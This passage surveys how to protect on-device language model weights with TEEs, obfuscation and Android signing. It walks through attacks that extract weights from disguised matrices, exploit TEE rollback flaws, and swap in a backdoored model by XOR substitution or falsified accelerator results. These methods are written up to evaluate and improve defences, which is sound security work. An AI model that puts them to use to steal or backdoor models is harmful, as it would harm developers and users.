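Subtracting the other three steps from the total gives the reading time, which is consistent with the storage speed of about 2 GB per second. Decryption takes only about 0.5% of the wait. Most of the delay comes from processing the prompt on the CPU instead of the NPU, which is 12.5 times faster for Llama-3-8B and would take about 13 seconds.

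### Loading weights while the model computes

A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the trusted application can load the weights for later layers while the processors work on earlier ones.

Suppose a model has n layers, each of which takes r seconds to load and c seconds to compute. Loading everything first takes n(r + c) seconds in total. If each layer loads during the computation of the one before, the total is about

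r + (n − 1) × max(r, c) + c

Loading Llama-3-8B, which includes clearing memory, reading and decrypting, takes 9.3 seconds, or about 0.29 seconds for each of its 32 layers. Computing on the NPU takes 13 seconds, or about 0.41 seconds per layer. Overlapping the two would cut the total from 22 seconds to a little over 13, so loading would add little to the user's wait.

This estimate is optimistic because the tasks compete for the CPU, which has to move memory, decrypt weights and do part of the model's arithmetic. TZ-LLM gives priority to arithmetic that is ready to run, and otherwise prepares the weights the model will need soonest. It also breaks the preparation into small pieces so arithmetic can interrupt it. With a fifth of the weights already in memory, the wait was at most 10.4% longer than the theoretical minimum.

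When memory allows, TZ-LLM keeps some weights in the secure world between requests. It releases the last layers first, so the protected block stays contiguous and the next request can start immediately with the early layers. It also saves a snapshot of the prepared software, which avoids most of the 2.3-second initialisation.

TZ-LLM loads all of a model's weights, so it is less suitable for models that use only some of them for each request, such as Apple's 20-billion-parameter model.

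### Splitting the neural processor's driver

The test board's NPU driver, the software that operates the NPU, comes to an estimated 60,000 lines of code, including the parts of Linux it depends on. Moving all of this into the secure world would add many possible flaws. It would also slow the model down, because the driver would have to restart at each switch between worlds, which takes 32 milliseconds. Even one switch per layer would add about a second per token for Llama-3-8B.

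Wang and colleagues instead put only about 1,000 lines in the secure world. This part starts the model's NPU jobs and receives the results. The original driver stays in Linux, where it manages power and decides whose turn it is. For each secure job, it places an empty "shadow" job in its queue. When the shadow job's turn comes, the secure driver takes over:

1. It blocks Linux from the NPU's controls.
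2. It waits for any job that Linux has already started to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the protected memory and starts the secure job.

The old job must finish before the NPU gains access to protected memory, because otherwise that job could copy weights into ordinary memory. The secure driver also numbers its jobs, so a compromised Linux cannot repeat or reorder them.

The 1,000 lines do not include llama.cpp, the program that runs the model, which is also in the secure world. A flaw in llama.cpp could expose the weights, although the design isolates the program from other trusted applications.

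### Gains and remaining costs

The team tested four models on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with a mobile-type processor, 16 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. The tasks were conversation, summarising chats and operating apps. The table compares TZ-LLM with three alternatives.

| Compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The simple secure version | 76% to 91% shorter | 1% to 23% faster |
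| An unprotected model read from storage | 5% to 28% longer | 1% to 5% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8% to 21% longer on two tasks; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times in conversation | 1% to 5% slower |

The NPU helps much less after the first token because the model then produces one token at a time, which leaves most of the NPU idle. TZ-LLM's overhead is largest with short prompts, when there is little computing to hide the loading time. Compared with a model already in memory, the overhead reached 8.5 times in one test but was only 13% to 19% with 512-token prompts. Compared with a model read from storage, the overhead was largest with 128-token prompts, adding 22% to 55% to the wait.

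Other programs slowed by up to 6.7% while the model was processing its prompt. These are good results for an 8-billion-parameter model, but they might be worse on a phone with slower storage or less free memory.

### What the design does not protect

TZ-LLM's security depends on the TEE's operating system, the secure monitor, the trusted application that runs the model, and the hardware. TZ-LLM assumes an attacker may control everything in the normal world and even other trusted applications.

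Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone who can read the memory chips directly may be able to read the weights. They also exclude side channels such as electromagnetic leakage, and denial of service, since a hostile operating system can always stop the model from running. Their design adds two side channels, because an attacker who controls Linux can see how much memory each group of weights needs and how long each NPU job takes. These could reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

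TZ-LLM also doesn't protect the user's conversation. An ordinary app sends the prompt and receives the answer, so an attacker who controls the operating system can read both and use them to train an imitation of the model.

### Secrecy without proof of origin

Keeping weights secret does not by itself prevent replacement. Some common ciphers combine the data w with a secret stream of bits k and store the result:

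c = w XOR k

XOR flips each bit of w where k has a 1, and doing it twice restores the original. An attacker who knows w, perhaps because someone leaked the model, can store c XOR w XOR w′ in its place, where w′ is a backdoored model. When the TEE decrypts this, it gets

(c XOR w XOR w′) XOR k = w′

An attacker can replace the model without learning the key unless the TEE authenticates the weights as well as decrypting them.

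TZ-LLM uses checksums to check what it reads from storage, but Wang and colleagues do not explain whether a secret key or signature protects those checksums. If neither does, an attacker who changes the file may be able to calculate a matching checksum. They also describe no safeguard against Linux supplying an older version of the model whose encryption and checksum are still valid. TZ-LLM is designed to prevent theft, and there is much less evidence that it prevents replacement.

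An attacker who controls the operating system could bypass the protected model by sending the user's prompt to another model in the normal world and showing that model's answer in the app.

FlexServe, from the same institute in Shanghai, aims to protect integrity as well as secrecy. It signs a proof that contains hashes of the request and the answer, and another device can check this proof. But the request identifies the model only by an index number, so the proof does not show that the weights stored under that number are the developer's. To show that, the proof would also need to include a hash of the weights, as some forms of remote attestation do.

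### Protecting memory page by page

FlexServe still runs the model in TrustZone's secure world but borrows memory differently. A small monitor controls a second set of page tables, which tell the processor where each small piece of memory is. To protect a piece, the monitor removes it from the normal world's table, so the protected pieces can be anywhere in memory. This reduced the time to obtain 8 GB from 6.44 to 0.57 seconds.

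When no weights were kept in memory, FlexServe produced its first token 1.85 times faster on average than a TrustZone design that, like TZ-LLM, used the NPU and overlapped loading with computing. The advantage disappeared when the rest of the phone's memory was free, because the TrustZone design could then clear an unbroken block of memory quickly too.

Wang and colleagues had considered page tables but rejected them because the extra lookups slow every other program while the protection is on. They measured an average performance loss of 2.0% and a maximum of 9.8%. Wu and colleagues found a similar average, 2.46%, but their system turns the protection off when nobody is using the model. Before doing so, the phone has to erase any weights left in memory, so the next request starts more slowly.

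### Protected virtual machines

Newer Android phones can also run protected virtual machines. A virtual machine is a separate operating system running under a control program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor prevents Android from reading a protected virtual machine's memory.

ASGARD runs models in such a virtual machine and gives it direct access to the NPU. This increased the total running time of a MobileNetV1 image classifier by 2.01%. The virtual machine can use the manufacturer's NPU software unchanged, whereas TrustZone's specialised operating systems usually cannot.

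The overhead was larger for small text models because the NPU did not support all of their operations. Each time an operation went back to the CPU, the processor had to leave the protected machine briefly, which made one text-generating model 34% slower. Moon and colleagues reduced the slowdown to 3% by grouping the unsupported operations. That model needed only about 23 MB of memory, so the result is little evidence of how much slower an 8 GB model would run.

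A protected virtual machine also depends on TrustZone being secure. On the chips that ASGARD supports, the secure world can read all of the normal world's memory, including the hypervisor's. An attacker who breaks into the secure world's operating system could therefore read the model.

### Arm's confidential computing architecture

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds protected virtual machines called realms, which the hardware isolates from both the normal world and TrustZone's secure world. A flaw in a trusted application would therefore not directly expose a model in a realm. Realms can also use any free memory, even if it isn't contiguous.

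*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models of up to 1.1 billion parameters in a simulated realm. The processor executed 17% to 22% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. The simulator cannot predict running times, so the slowdown on a real chip could be quite different.

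The team also tried to work out whether particular examples had been in the training data of two image models. Hiding the weights reduced the attacker's success rate by an average of 12.4 percentage points for one model and 4.2 for the other. Using only the second model's answers, the attacker was still right about 69% to 86% of the time.

A year later, *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) used a prototype of CCA on a small computer to put a language model, the agent software that used it and outside apps in separate realms. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a typical chatbot query took 290 seconds, about 4% longer than the 278 seconds it took with ordinary programs. Both times were long because the system used only the CPU of a slow board. The percentage might be higher with an NPU, since the fixed time added by isolation would be a larger part of a shorter wait.

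According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, Realms by themselves currently protect only work on the CPU, not on accelerators, though research prototypes have extended them further. In April 2026, no hardware with built-in CCA was on sale.

| Design | Largest model tested | Accelerator | Cost compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | 8 billion parameters | NPU | First token 5% to 28% later; later tokens 1% to 5% slower |
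| FlexServe | 8 billion parameters | NPU | Later tokens 0.6% to 6% slower |
| ASGARD | Small image and text models | NPU | From 1% faster to 6% slower after grouping operations |
| Simulated CCA realm | 1.1 billion parameters | None | 17% to 22% more instructions |
| AgenTEE | 1 billion parameters | None | About 4% slower |

These percentages can't be used to rank the designs, because the models, hardware and baselines differ. TZ-LLM and FlexServe provide the best evidence for large language models because they ran 8-billion-parameter models with an NPU.

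### Old flaws in fully updated phones

All of these designs depend on trusted software without serious flaws, and phone TEEs have had many. *Aster* (2024) describes Boomerang attacks, in which an ordinary app gives a trusted application the address of memory that the app may not read. The trusted application, which has more privileges, reads the memory and returns the contents. Other attacks do not need a programming mistake. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes CLKSCREW, which manipulates the processor's power management to cause errors. The attackers used these errors to extract secret keys and bypass signature checks.

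An update may not protect a phone that still accepts the old software. Trusted applications carry the manufacturer's signature, and the signature on an old version remains valid after the update. An attacker who controls Android can load that version and exploit the flaw that the update fixed. To prevent this rollback attack, the TEE has to store the newest version number and reject anything older.

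Many manufacturers have not done this consistently. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer (2024) collected 35,541 copies of trusted applications from 1,330 system images for phones by five manufacturers. They traced 37 known flaws and found 2,582 cases in which a phone would have accepted a vulnerable version. In 265 cases, this was still true of the latest system image. They also broke into two makes of TEE on fully updated phones. Samsung told them that models released after the Galaxy S22 prevent such rollbacks, but it could not add the protection to the vulnerable phones they had reported.

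The problem remained in December 2025, when 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp presented an attack on Xiaomi phones in *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at a hacker conference. A fully updated Redmi Note 11 still accepted an old trusted application with a flaw from 2023. They also showed how an attacker with administrator access in Android could gain the secure monitor's privileges. On a phone running TZ-LLM, an attacker with those privileges could read the weights and probably replace them. Realms would not prevent this, because the monitor can access their memory too.

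Version numbers also need safe storage. Phones can keep them in a protected part of the storage chip, but *Keyless Entry* (2025) describes how someone with physical access can attack this area with electromagnetic pulses. It also cites an earlier attack that lowered a stored version number and returned a wiped Android phone to its state before the wipe.

### No sign of a shipped product

No phone on sale appears to run a language model inside its TEE. Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier proposals for protecting models with TrustZone had "not seen adoption in practice". A year later, Wu and colleagues reported that existing phones always leave the NPU in the normal world, so a language model in the secure world would have to run on the CPU alone.

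TZ-LLM needs only about 110 new lines of code in the TEE's operating system and 364 in Linux, but normally only the phone's manufacturer, not an app developer, can install such changes. The manufacturer would also need to sign the trusted application that runs the model.

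## Obfuscated weights on an untrusted processor, and the Collapse attack

Other designs leave the accelerator in the normal world and send it disguised weights, rather than bringing the NPU into the secure world as TZ-LLM does. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a TEE without an accelerator does this slowly. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts a TEE's speed at about a thirtieth of a GPU's.

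For one layer of a model, let X be the input and W the private weights. The designs work in three steps:

1. The TEE turns W into a disguised matrix, O(W), and gives it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator calculates X·O(W).
3. The TEE uses its secret settings to turn the result into XW, the answer that the original layer would have given.

The TEE also does the small operations between the multiplications. Whoever controls the phone can read everything the accelerator receives, so the weights stay secret only if nobody can recover W from O(W).

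### Why a perfect disguise saves no time

The safest disguise adds a random number to every weight. If R is a full matrix of random numbers, the accelerator receives W + R and the TEE subtracts the effect of R:

X(W + R) − XR = XW

If the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, and every value in R is equally likely, then W + R reveals nothing about W. But R is as large as W, so the TEE has to do as much work to calculate XR and remove the mask as it would to calculate XW itself. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the accelerator and the TEE would each need 589,824 multiplications for each row of input. The TEE can't calculate XR in advance, because X depends on what the user types.

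*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why practical designs choose disguises with a simple structure. Removing such a disguise takes little computation, but its structure also gives an attacker something to look for.

### Four cheap disguises

Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes rely on just four obfuscation methods. In the table, Y is the accelerator's result, X has m rows, and W is an n × n matrix.

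| Disguise | What the accelerator receives | How the TEE recovers XW | Work for the TEE | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation: reorder the columns | WΠ | YΠ⁻¹ | Moving mn numbers, no arithmetic | TransLinkGuard |
| Column scaling: multiply each column by a secret number | WD | YD⁻¹ | mn divisions | Soter, TSQP |
| Sparse mask: change a few weights | W + S | Y − XS | m multiplications per changed weight | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
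| Low-rank mask: add combinations of a few secret columns | W + ABᵀ | Y − (XA)Bᵀ | About 2mnr multiplications | LoRO |

In the low-rank mask, A and B have n rows but only r columns, where r is the rank. The mask changes every weight, but each of its columns is a combination of the same r columns of A. With n = 768 and r = 2, the TEE performs 3,072 multiplications per row of input instead of 589,824.

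The seventh scheme, ArrowCloak, combines a permutation, scaling and a low-rank mask. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier disguises did not work with quantized models, so TSQP trains the model to allow for quantization.

Designers can combine the disguises in any order, but Zhou and colleagues proved that the result always fits one formula, where L stands for ABᵀ:

O(W) = (W + S + L)DΠ

A successful attack on this formula therefore threatens every combination.

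Counting only multiplications may make these designs look faster than they are. Zhou and colleagues timed a prototype running one block of BERT, a small language model, with ArrowCloak's disguise. The block took 923 milliseconds, including only 6 for the GPU's calculations. Moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 390 milliseconds, and recovering the true results took 461. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so better software would probably be much faster. But an accelerator saves no time if moving the data takes longer than doing the multiplication in the TEE.

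### Undoing a permutation and scaling

A small example shows how the obfuscation works and how it fails. Suppose W has the columns (1, 3) and (2, 4). The TEE swaps them, then multiplies the new first column by 5 and the new second column by 0.5. The accelerator receives the columns (10, 20) and (0.5, 1.5).

For the input (1, 1), the accelerator adds up each column and returns (30, 2). The TEE divides these by 5 and 0.5 to get (6, 4), then swaps them to get (4, 6). This is correct, since 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6.

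The disguise changed the order and length of the columns but not their directions. An arrow from (0, 0) to (10, 20) points the same way as one to (2, 4). This matters because many developers start from a public model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), which usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the public model's columns are (1.1, 3) and (2, 3.9). The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point exactly the same way:

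cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

| Disguised column | Similarity to (1.1, 3) | Similarity to (2, 3.9) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | 0.9937 | 0.9999 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.9996 | 0.9885 |

The best matches reveal the swap. The attacker can then estimate the scaling by comparing the lengths of matched columns. The column (10, 20) is 5.10 times as long as (2, 3.9), so dividing by 5.10 gives (1.96, 3.92), close to the private column (2, 4). All four similarities are high here because each column has only two numbers. In a real layer, columns have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and unrelated columns usually point in very different directions, so the correct match is much easier to see.

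### Keeping only some layers in the TEE

Some earlier designs did not disguise the weights. DarkneTZ (2020) kept the last layers of a model in the TEE and left the others readable on the accelerator, on the assumption that the readable layers would be of little use alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with an attacker who copies the readable layers into a public model, queries the protected model and trains the combined model on the answers. The attacker used less than 1% as much data as the developer had. On ResNet18, an image classifier, and CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, the copy reached 70.1% accuracy when DarkneTZ kept the last layer in the TEE. It would have reached 81.6% with no protection and 15.4% with the whole model in the TEE. Four other designs protected the model little better overall. One of them, ShadowNet, also disguised the weights, but the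 attacker recovered 95% of them.

Putting more layers in the TEE improves protection, but it is hard to know how many are enough. In 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, a DarkneTZ-style design matched the protection of a fully shielded model only when the entire model was in the TEE. In the other four, 37% to 69% of the calculations had to run there, and the researchers found no way to predict the share without testing.

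They traced the problem to dividing a model after training it on private data, when every layer already contains some private information. Their design, TEESlice, divides the model first. It leaves a public model unchanged on the accelerator and adds small private "slices" between its layers. Only the slices are trained on the private data, and they stay in the TEE. Training removes the least useful slices as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of the original model's.

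On average, the TEE did only about 5% of the calculations. The design was 6 to 47 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE on a desktop computer, but 1.4 to 12 times slower than an unprotected model. Accuracy hardly changed on average, but ResNet18 lost about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

Attacks on TEESlice did slightly better than attacks on a fully shielded model in 8 of the 12 cases. A separate test with up to 30,000 queries found no significant difference. The evidence for its secrecy is therefore fairly good, because the readable weights were already public. But a developer has to design and train the model this way from the start, so TEESlice cannot protect a finished model.

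### ArrowMatch, ArrowCloak and the shared direction

ArrowMatch (2025) turned the comparison of column directions into an attack on disguised language models. It finds the order of the columns from a public model, then uses the protected model's answers to correct their lengths. The same researchers proposed ArrowCloak to stop it. ArrowCloak adds a different amount of one secret column, v, to each private column wᵢ:

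w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. The TEE then shuffles the results. This changes the columns' directions, and ArrowMatch did little better against it than an attack that used only the model's answers.

But every column is shifted by a multiple of the same vector, v. Suppose the private columns are (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 4), and v is (0, 0, 1). Adding 50v to the first and −30v to the second gives (1, 3, 52) and (2, 1, −26). Only the third numbers have changed, so an attacker who ignores them still sees the original (1, 3) and (2, 1).

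In practice v can point in any direction, so the attacker has to find it first. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found it with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of columns varies most. The masks are so large that v stands out. In three models, the estimate was within 0.032 degrees of v. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, removes that direction from both the disguised and the public weights, matches their columns and estimates the secret numbers.

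The Collapse attack correctly matched at least 99.92% of the columns in all six tests, without querying the protected model. A copy of BERT gave the same answer as the original on 99.5% of test sentences, and the attack took about 12 seconds. Copies of two image generators were less exact. For the one that draws emoji, six sample pictures from the copy showed the same main subjects as the original's but differed in details.

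ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. Much modern cryptography relies on LWE. To support the claim, the designers needed to show that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to look like LWE, which proves nothing about how hard they are to solve. The conversion to whole numbers was also wrong, because it multiplied one side of the equation by the scaling factor twice and the other side only once.

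ArrowCloak could use more secret columns, which means a mask of higher rank. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative:

| Rank of the mask | Columns matched correctly | Copy agrees with the original | TEE's work compared with doing the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
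| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48% agreement is about what guessing would achieve. But by then the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the accelerator, which is the same problem as with a full random mask. The result may also overstate the protection, since the attacker made no queries. An attacker who queried the model could use its answers to train the copy further.

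### Noise prepared in advance

TransLinkGuard reorders weights and also has to hide the numbers that pass between layers. At one point, the accelerator calculates a list of numbers, a, which must be put in a secret order for the next multiplication. If the TEE only reordered the list, an attacker could compare the two versions and learn the order. The TEE therefore adds random noise m to the list before reordering it, and later subtracts the noise's contribution, mW, from the result.

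Unlike XR, the correction mW doesn't depend on the user's input, so the TEE can prepare it in advance. But the noise has to be new each time to be secure. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found that calculating a new correction for every operation made LLaMA-3 8B take 187 seconds to produce its first token. It is faster to store a few noise lists with their corrections and combine them in random amounts. With 10 stored lists, the first token took 3.6 seconds.

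The random-looking combinations all come from the same 10 lists. Suppose the TEE had stored only one list, which becomes (1, 2, 3) after the secret reordering. An attacker who submits only zeros might get back (4, 8, 12), which reveals the 1:2:3 ratio. If the attacker then submits (1, 0, 0) and gets (7, 14, 22), which is 7 × (1, 2, 3) plus a 1 in the third position, the secret order must move the first number to third place. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole order.

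With 10 lists, the attacker needs about 10 queries to learn the noise and one more for each position. For LLaMA-3 8B, this came to 14,346 queries and 6.2 minutes per layer. The model has 32 layers, so at that speed the whole attack would take at least three hours. The reconstructed model and the original both scored 82.34% on a mathematics test. Storing more noise lists only made the attack slower.

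Saini and colleagues did not need a public base model, but their attacker must be able to feed chosen numbers into the TEE, whereas ArrowRevelio only reads what the accelerator receives. They also tested their own implementation of TransLinkGuard with stored noise, so the result does not apply to a version that generates new noise every time.

### How Collapse removes all four disguises

Zhou and colleagues designed Collapse to attack the general formula. The attacker controls the device and knows which public model the developer started from. They can also collect labelled examples by querying the protected model, up to 1% of the number in the original training set. For MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, that is about 3,900 examples.

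The attacker also needs at least four disguised versions of the same weights. Many schemes produce these because they regularly change their secret settings for security. In the main attack, the permutation, scaling and low-rank mask change from version to version, while the sparse mask stays the same.

To match columns between two versions, the attacker takes k columns from each and calculates how many independent directions they contain together. If both groups come from the same k private columns, the total is k + 2r, with one direction for each private column and r for each of the two rank-r masks. Every private column that appears in only the second group adds one more. With 32 columns from each version and masks of rank 2, a perfect match gives 36 and a single wrong column gives 37. The attacker swaps columns and repeats the test to work out which ones correspond.

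**Removing the low-rank masks.** Each mask affects only a few directions out of hundreds. The attacker divides four versions into two pairs and finds the directions the masks affect in each pair. The parts of a column hidden in one pair are visible in the other, so the attacker can combine the pairs to recover the column without its masks.

**Using the public model.** The attacker can now recover the original order of the columns by comparing them with the public model's columns using cosine similarity. Weights that differ unusually from the public model's probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. A short round of training on the labelled examples corrects the scaling and most remaining errors.

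Zhou and colleagues tested BERT, the image classifier ViT-Base, and the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5. They compared the copies with an upper and a lower reference. The upper reference is the private model after training on the same small set of examples. The lower, "black-box" reference is a public model trained on those examples without using the disguised weights.

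| Model and task | Black-box reference | Copy despite ArrowCloak | Copy despite all four disguises | Private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, pictures | 68.4% | 89.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| BERT, film reviews | 58.2% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentence pairs | 66.4% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sentence pairs | 72.4% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Average of all 10 combinations | 62.5% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

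Copies of models protected by NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP and TransLinkGuard also averaged between 90.5% and 90.6%. In all 60 tests, the copy came within 3 percentage points of the private model. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results are so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain them.

The black-box reference is less convincing, because a score of 58% on film reviews is little better than guessing and a more careful attacker might train a better imitation without the disguised weights. Breaking the disguises would then look less damaging, but they would be no more secure.

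Changing the secret settings more often can help the attacker, since each change provides another version to compare. Keeping the settings fixed doesn't stop ArrowRevelio, which needs only one version. Zhou and colleagues also outline how an attacker could handle a sparse mask that changed each time.

The largest model in these tests had 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models have more columns to match, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the column count. A layer with 4,096 columns would need about 28 times as many comparisons as one with 768, so the attack would take longer, but the method doesn't depend on the model being small.

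### Mixing the columns

Collapse works because each disguised column still comes mainly from one private column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose an extended scheme that mixes columns in pairs. For the small layer above, with columns (1, 3) and (2, 4), the TEE could use this mixture:

- first disguised column: (1, 3) + 2 × (2, 4) = (5, 11)
- second disguised column: (1, 3) + 3 × (2, 4) = (7, 15)

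For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns (16, 22). The TEE calculates 3 × 16 − 2 × 22 = 4 and 22 − 16 = 6, again giving the correct answer, (4, 6). Neither disguised column points in the same direction as a private one. The full scheme also mixes the rows of the weights, changes the input to match, and still uses sparse and low-rank masks. In the prototype, a BERT block took 903 milliseconds, about the same as with ArrowCloak.

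Against this scheme, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as the black-box reference, but results varied widely. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, the copy scored 66.9%, almost 16 points above the reference. In four of nine cases, the copy scored below the reference, though in one of them by only 0.1 points. These lower scores don't mean the scheme gives extra protection, because an attacker could ignore the disguised weights and train the public model instead.

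Zhou and colleagues tested the extended scheme only against the existing version of Collapse, which looks for unmixed columns. They left attacks designed for the extended scheme to future work, and do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop, but failed against later ones.

An attacker might, for example, use the public model to work out which columns the TEE had mixed. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility for GroupCover, an earlier scheme that mixes columns based on their similarity. The new scheme could choose its pairs at random, and its mixed rows would make the search harder, but nobody has shown that these measures would prevent it.

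### Why fine-tuned models are more exposed

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all compare the private weights with those of a public model. The choice of public model matters because two models can have the same structure and similar abilities without having similar weights. Liu and colleagues showed this by attacking a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an older language model. When they used the exact public model the developer had started from, they matched every column. When they used a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained separately, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy judged film reviews correctly 52% of the time.

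The developer gains little by keeping the base model's name secret, because an attacker can try several public models and see which gives the clearest matches. On Liu and colleagues' measure of clarity, the correct GPT-2 model scored 0.80 and the separately trained one scored 0.01.

If a model was trained privately from scratch, the attacker has no related public model to compare it with. Its weights may still be vulnerable, because the first two stages of Collapse do not use a public model and could remove the low-rank masks. The attacker would then have to find the order and scaling in some other way, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. The attack on stored noise works whether or not a related public model exists.

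Few app developers can afford to train a language model from scratch, so most who might want this protection have the more exposed kind of model. Even a large company may have one. Google's newest Gemini Nano, for example, is based on Gemma 4, which is public.

### Whether the TEE checks the accelerator's answers

ArrowCloak and the extended scheme assume an "honest but curious" attacker, who reads the weights but lets the accelerator calculate correctly. This assumption is reasonable for a thief who wants a copy, but not for someone who wants to change what the model does, because an attacker who controls the accelerator can make it use other weights or return false results.

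In the first example above, the accelerator should return (30, 2). If it returns (30, 4), the TEE divides, swaps and gets (8, 6) instead of (4, 6), with no sign that anything is wrong. An attacker who has worked out the disguise can choose such changes precisely, and could use them to add a backdoor without altering the weights stored in the TEE.

TEESlice can check the accelerator with Freivalds' algorithm. The TEE picks a secret random list of numbers, s, and calculates Ws in advance. For each answer, it then tests whether

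(XW)s = X(Ws)

If s is (2, 1), then Ws is (4, 10). For the input (1, 1), the right-hand side is 4 + 10 = 14. The correct answer, (4, 6), passes because 4 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 14, but the false answer (8, 6) gives 22 and fails. Each test of a 768-column layer takes about 1,500 multiplications instead of 589,824, and an attacker who doesn't know s is very unlikely to find a false answer that passes.

Soter and TSQP instead mix test inputs with the real data and compare the accelerator's outputs with the expected ones. To save time, they build every test input from a small fixed set (10 in Soter), which creates the same weakness as stored noise. In simulations, Saini and colleagues collected two batches of traffic and found the pattern common to both, which came from the test inputs. An attacker could then return correct outputs for the tests and falsify everything else.

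Even Freivalds' algorithm shows only that the accelerator used the same weights the TEE used to calculate Ws. If someone gave the TEE a backdoored model, every answer would still pass the check.

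## Signatures and attestation on Android: proving which model a device runs

A phone can detect a backdoored replacement by comparing the model with the one the developer released. Android routinely makes comparisons like this for apps and its own system files. Whether they protect a model depends mostly on how the model reached the phone.

### Following a model through the checks

A developer can sign a model file before releasing it in an Android app, but the signature has no effect unless a program on the phone checks it and refuses to load a model that fails.

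Android automatically checks the signature on a model that is inside the app's package. In the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v2*, the developer's tools divide the package into pieces of up to 1 MB, hash each piece, hash the combined results and sign the final hash. Changing one weight changes the final hash, so the phone rejects the package unless the attacker signs it again, as in the DeepPayload attack. Android 17 adds *APK signature scheme v3.2*, which uses two signature algorithms, one designed to resist quantum computers. These signatures don't cover a model that the app downloads later.

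Verified boot, Android's version of secure boot, checks the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the other system files for changes. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, the phone hashes small partitions (separate areas of storage) in full and checks large ones piece by piece as it reads them. If the phone finds an altered piece while running, it normally restarts, shows a warning and from then on returns an error instead of the altered data.

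Verified boot protects a model that the manufacturer stores on the read-only system partition. Apps keep their data on a writable partition, as nelenkov explained in *Using KitKat verified boot* (2014), and verified boot does not check it. According to *Verified boot* by Copperhead, the developer of a security-focused version of Android, an attacker who breaks into the system cannot make lasting changes to it, so they have to leave something on the data partition and break in again after each restart.

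An attacker has to break into a device only once to make an app keep using a backdoored model. The attacker could gain administrator rights, replace the app's downloaded model and lose those rights at the next restart. The operating system would then be genuine and pass every check, but the app would still load the attacker's model.

Android is built on Linux, which has a feature called fs-verity that could close this gap. It makes a single file read-only and checks each part of the file whenever the system reads it from storage. However, the Linux kernel documentation page *fs-verity* explains that other software must check whether the file's hash is the right one. The feature also doesn't prevent the file from being deleted or renamed, so an attacker with access to the folder could put another model there under the same name. The app therefore has to compare the hash with a signed value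 each time it opens the model.

A comment in Android's source code, as copied in AICP (a modified version of Android), describes how an app could verify files it downloads. The developer puts a public key in the app's package and signs the hash of each file. The app checks the signature before using the file. But ordinary apps can't turn on fs-verity. Hsieh's *Move 2 new FileIntegrityManager APIs to @SystemApi* restricted that function to privileged software because apps that used it might slow down storage for the whole phone. The restriction was to last until Android's developers fixed the performance problem. Google's *FileIntegrityManager* still lists only two public functions, neither of which turns on fs-verity.

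Instead, an ordinary app can itself hash the whole model before loading it. Reading a 4 GiB model would take about two seconds at the storage speed of the TZ-LLM test board, and calculating the hash could add to that.

| Check | When it happens | Model inside the app package | Model downloaded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature on the model | When some program checks it | Covered if checked | Covered if checked |
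| App package signature | When Android installs the app | Covered | Not covered |
| Verified boot | At startup and when the phone reads system files | Covered only on a system partition | Not covered |
| fs-verity | Whenever the phone reads part of the file | Covered if the system turns it on | Covered only if privileged software turns it on and something checks the hash |
| The app's own hash check | When the app loads the model | Covered | Covered |

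For most apps that download a model, this leaves only the first and last rows, and both apply only if the developer has written the check.

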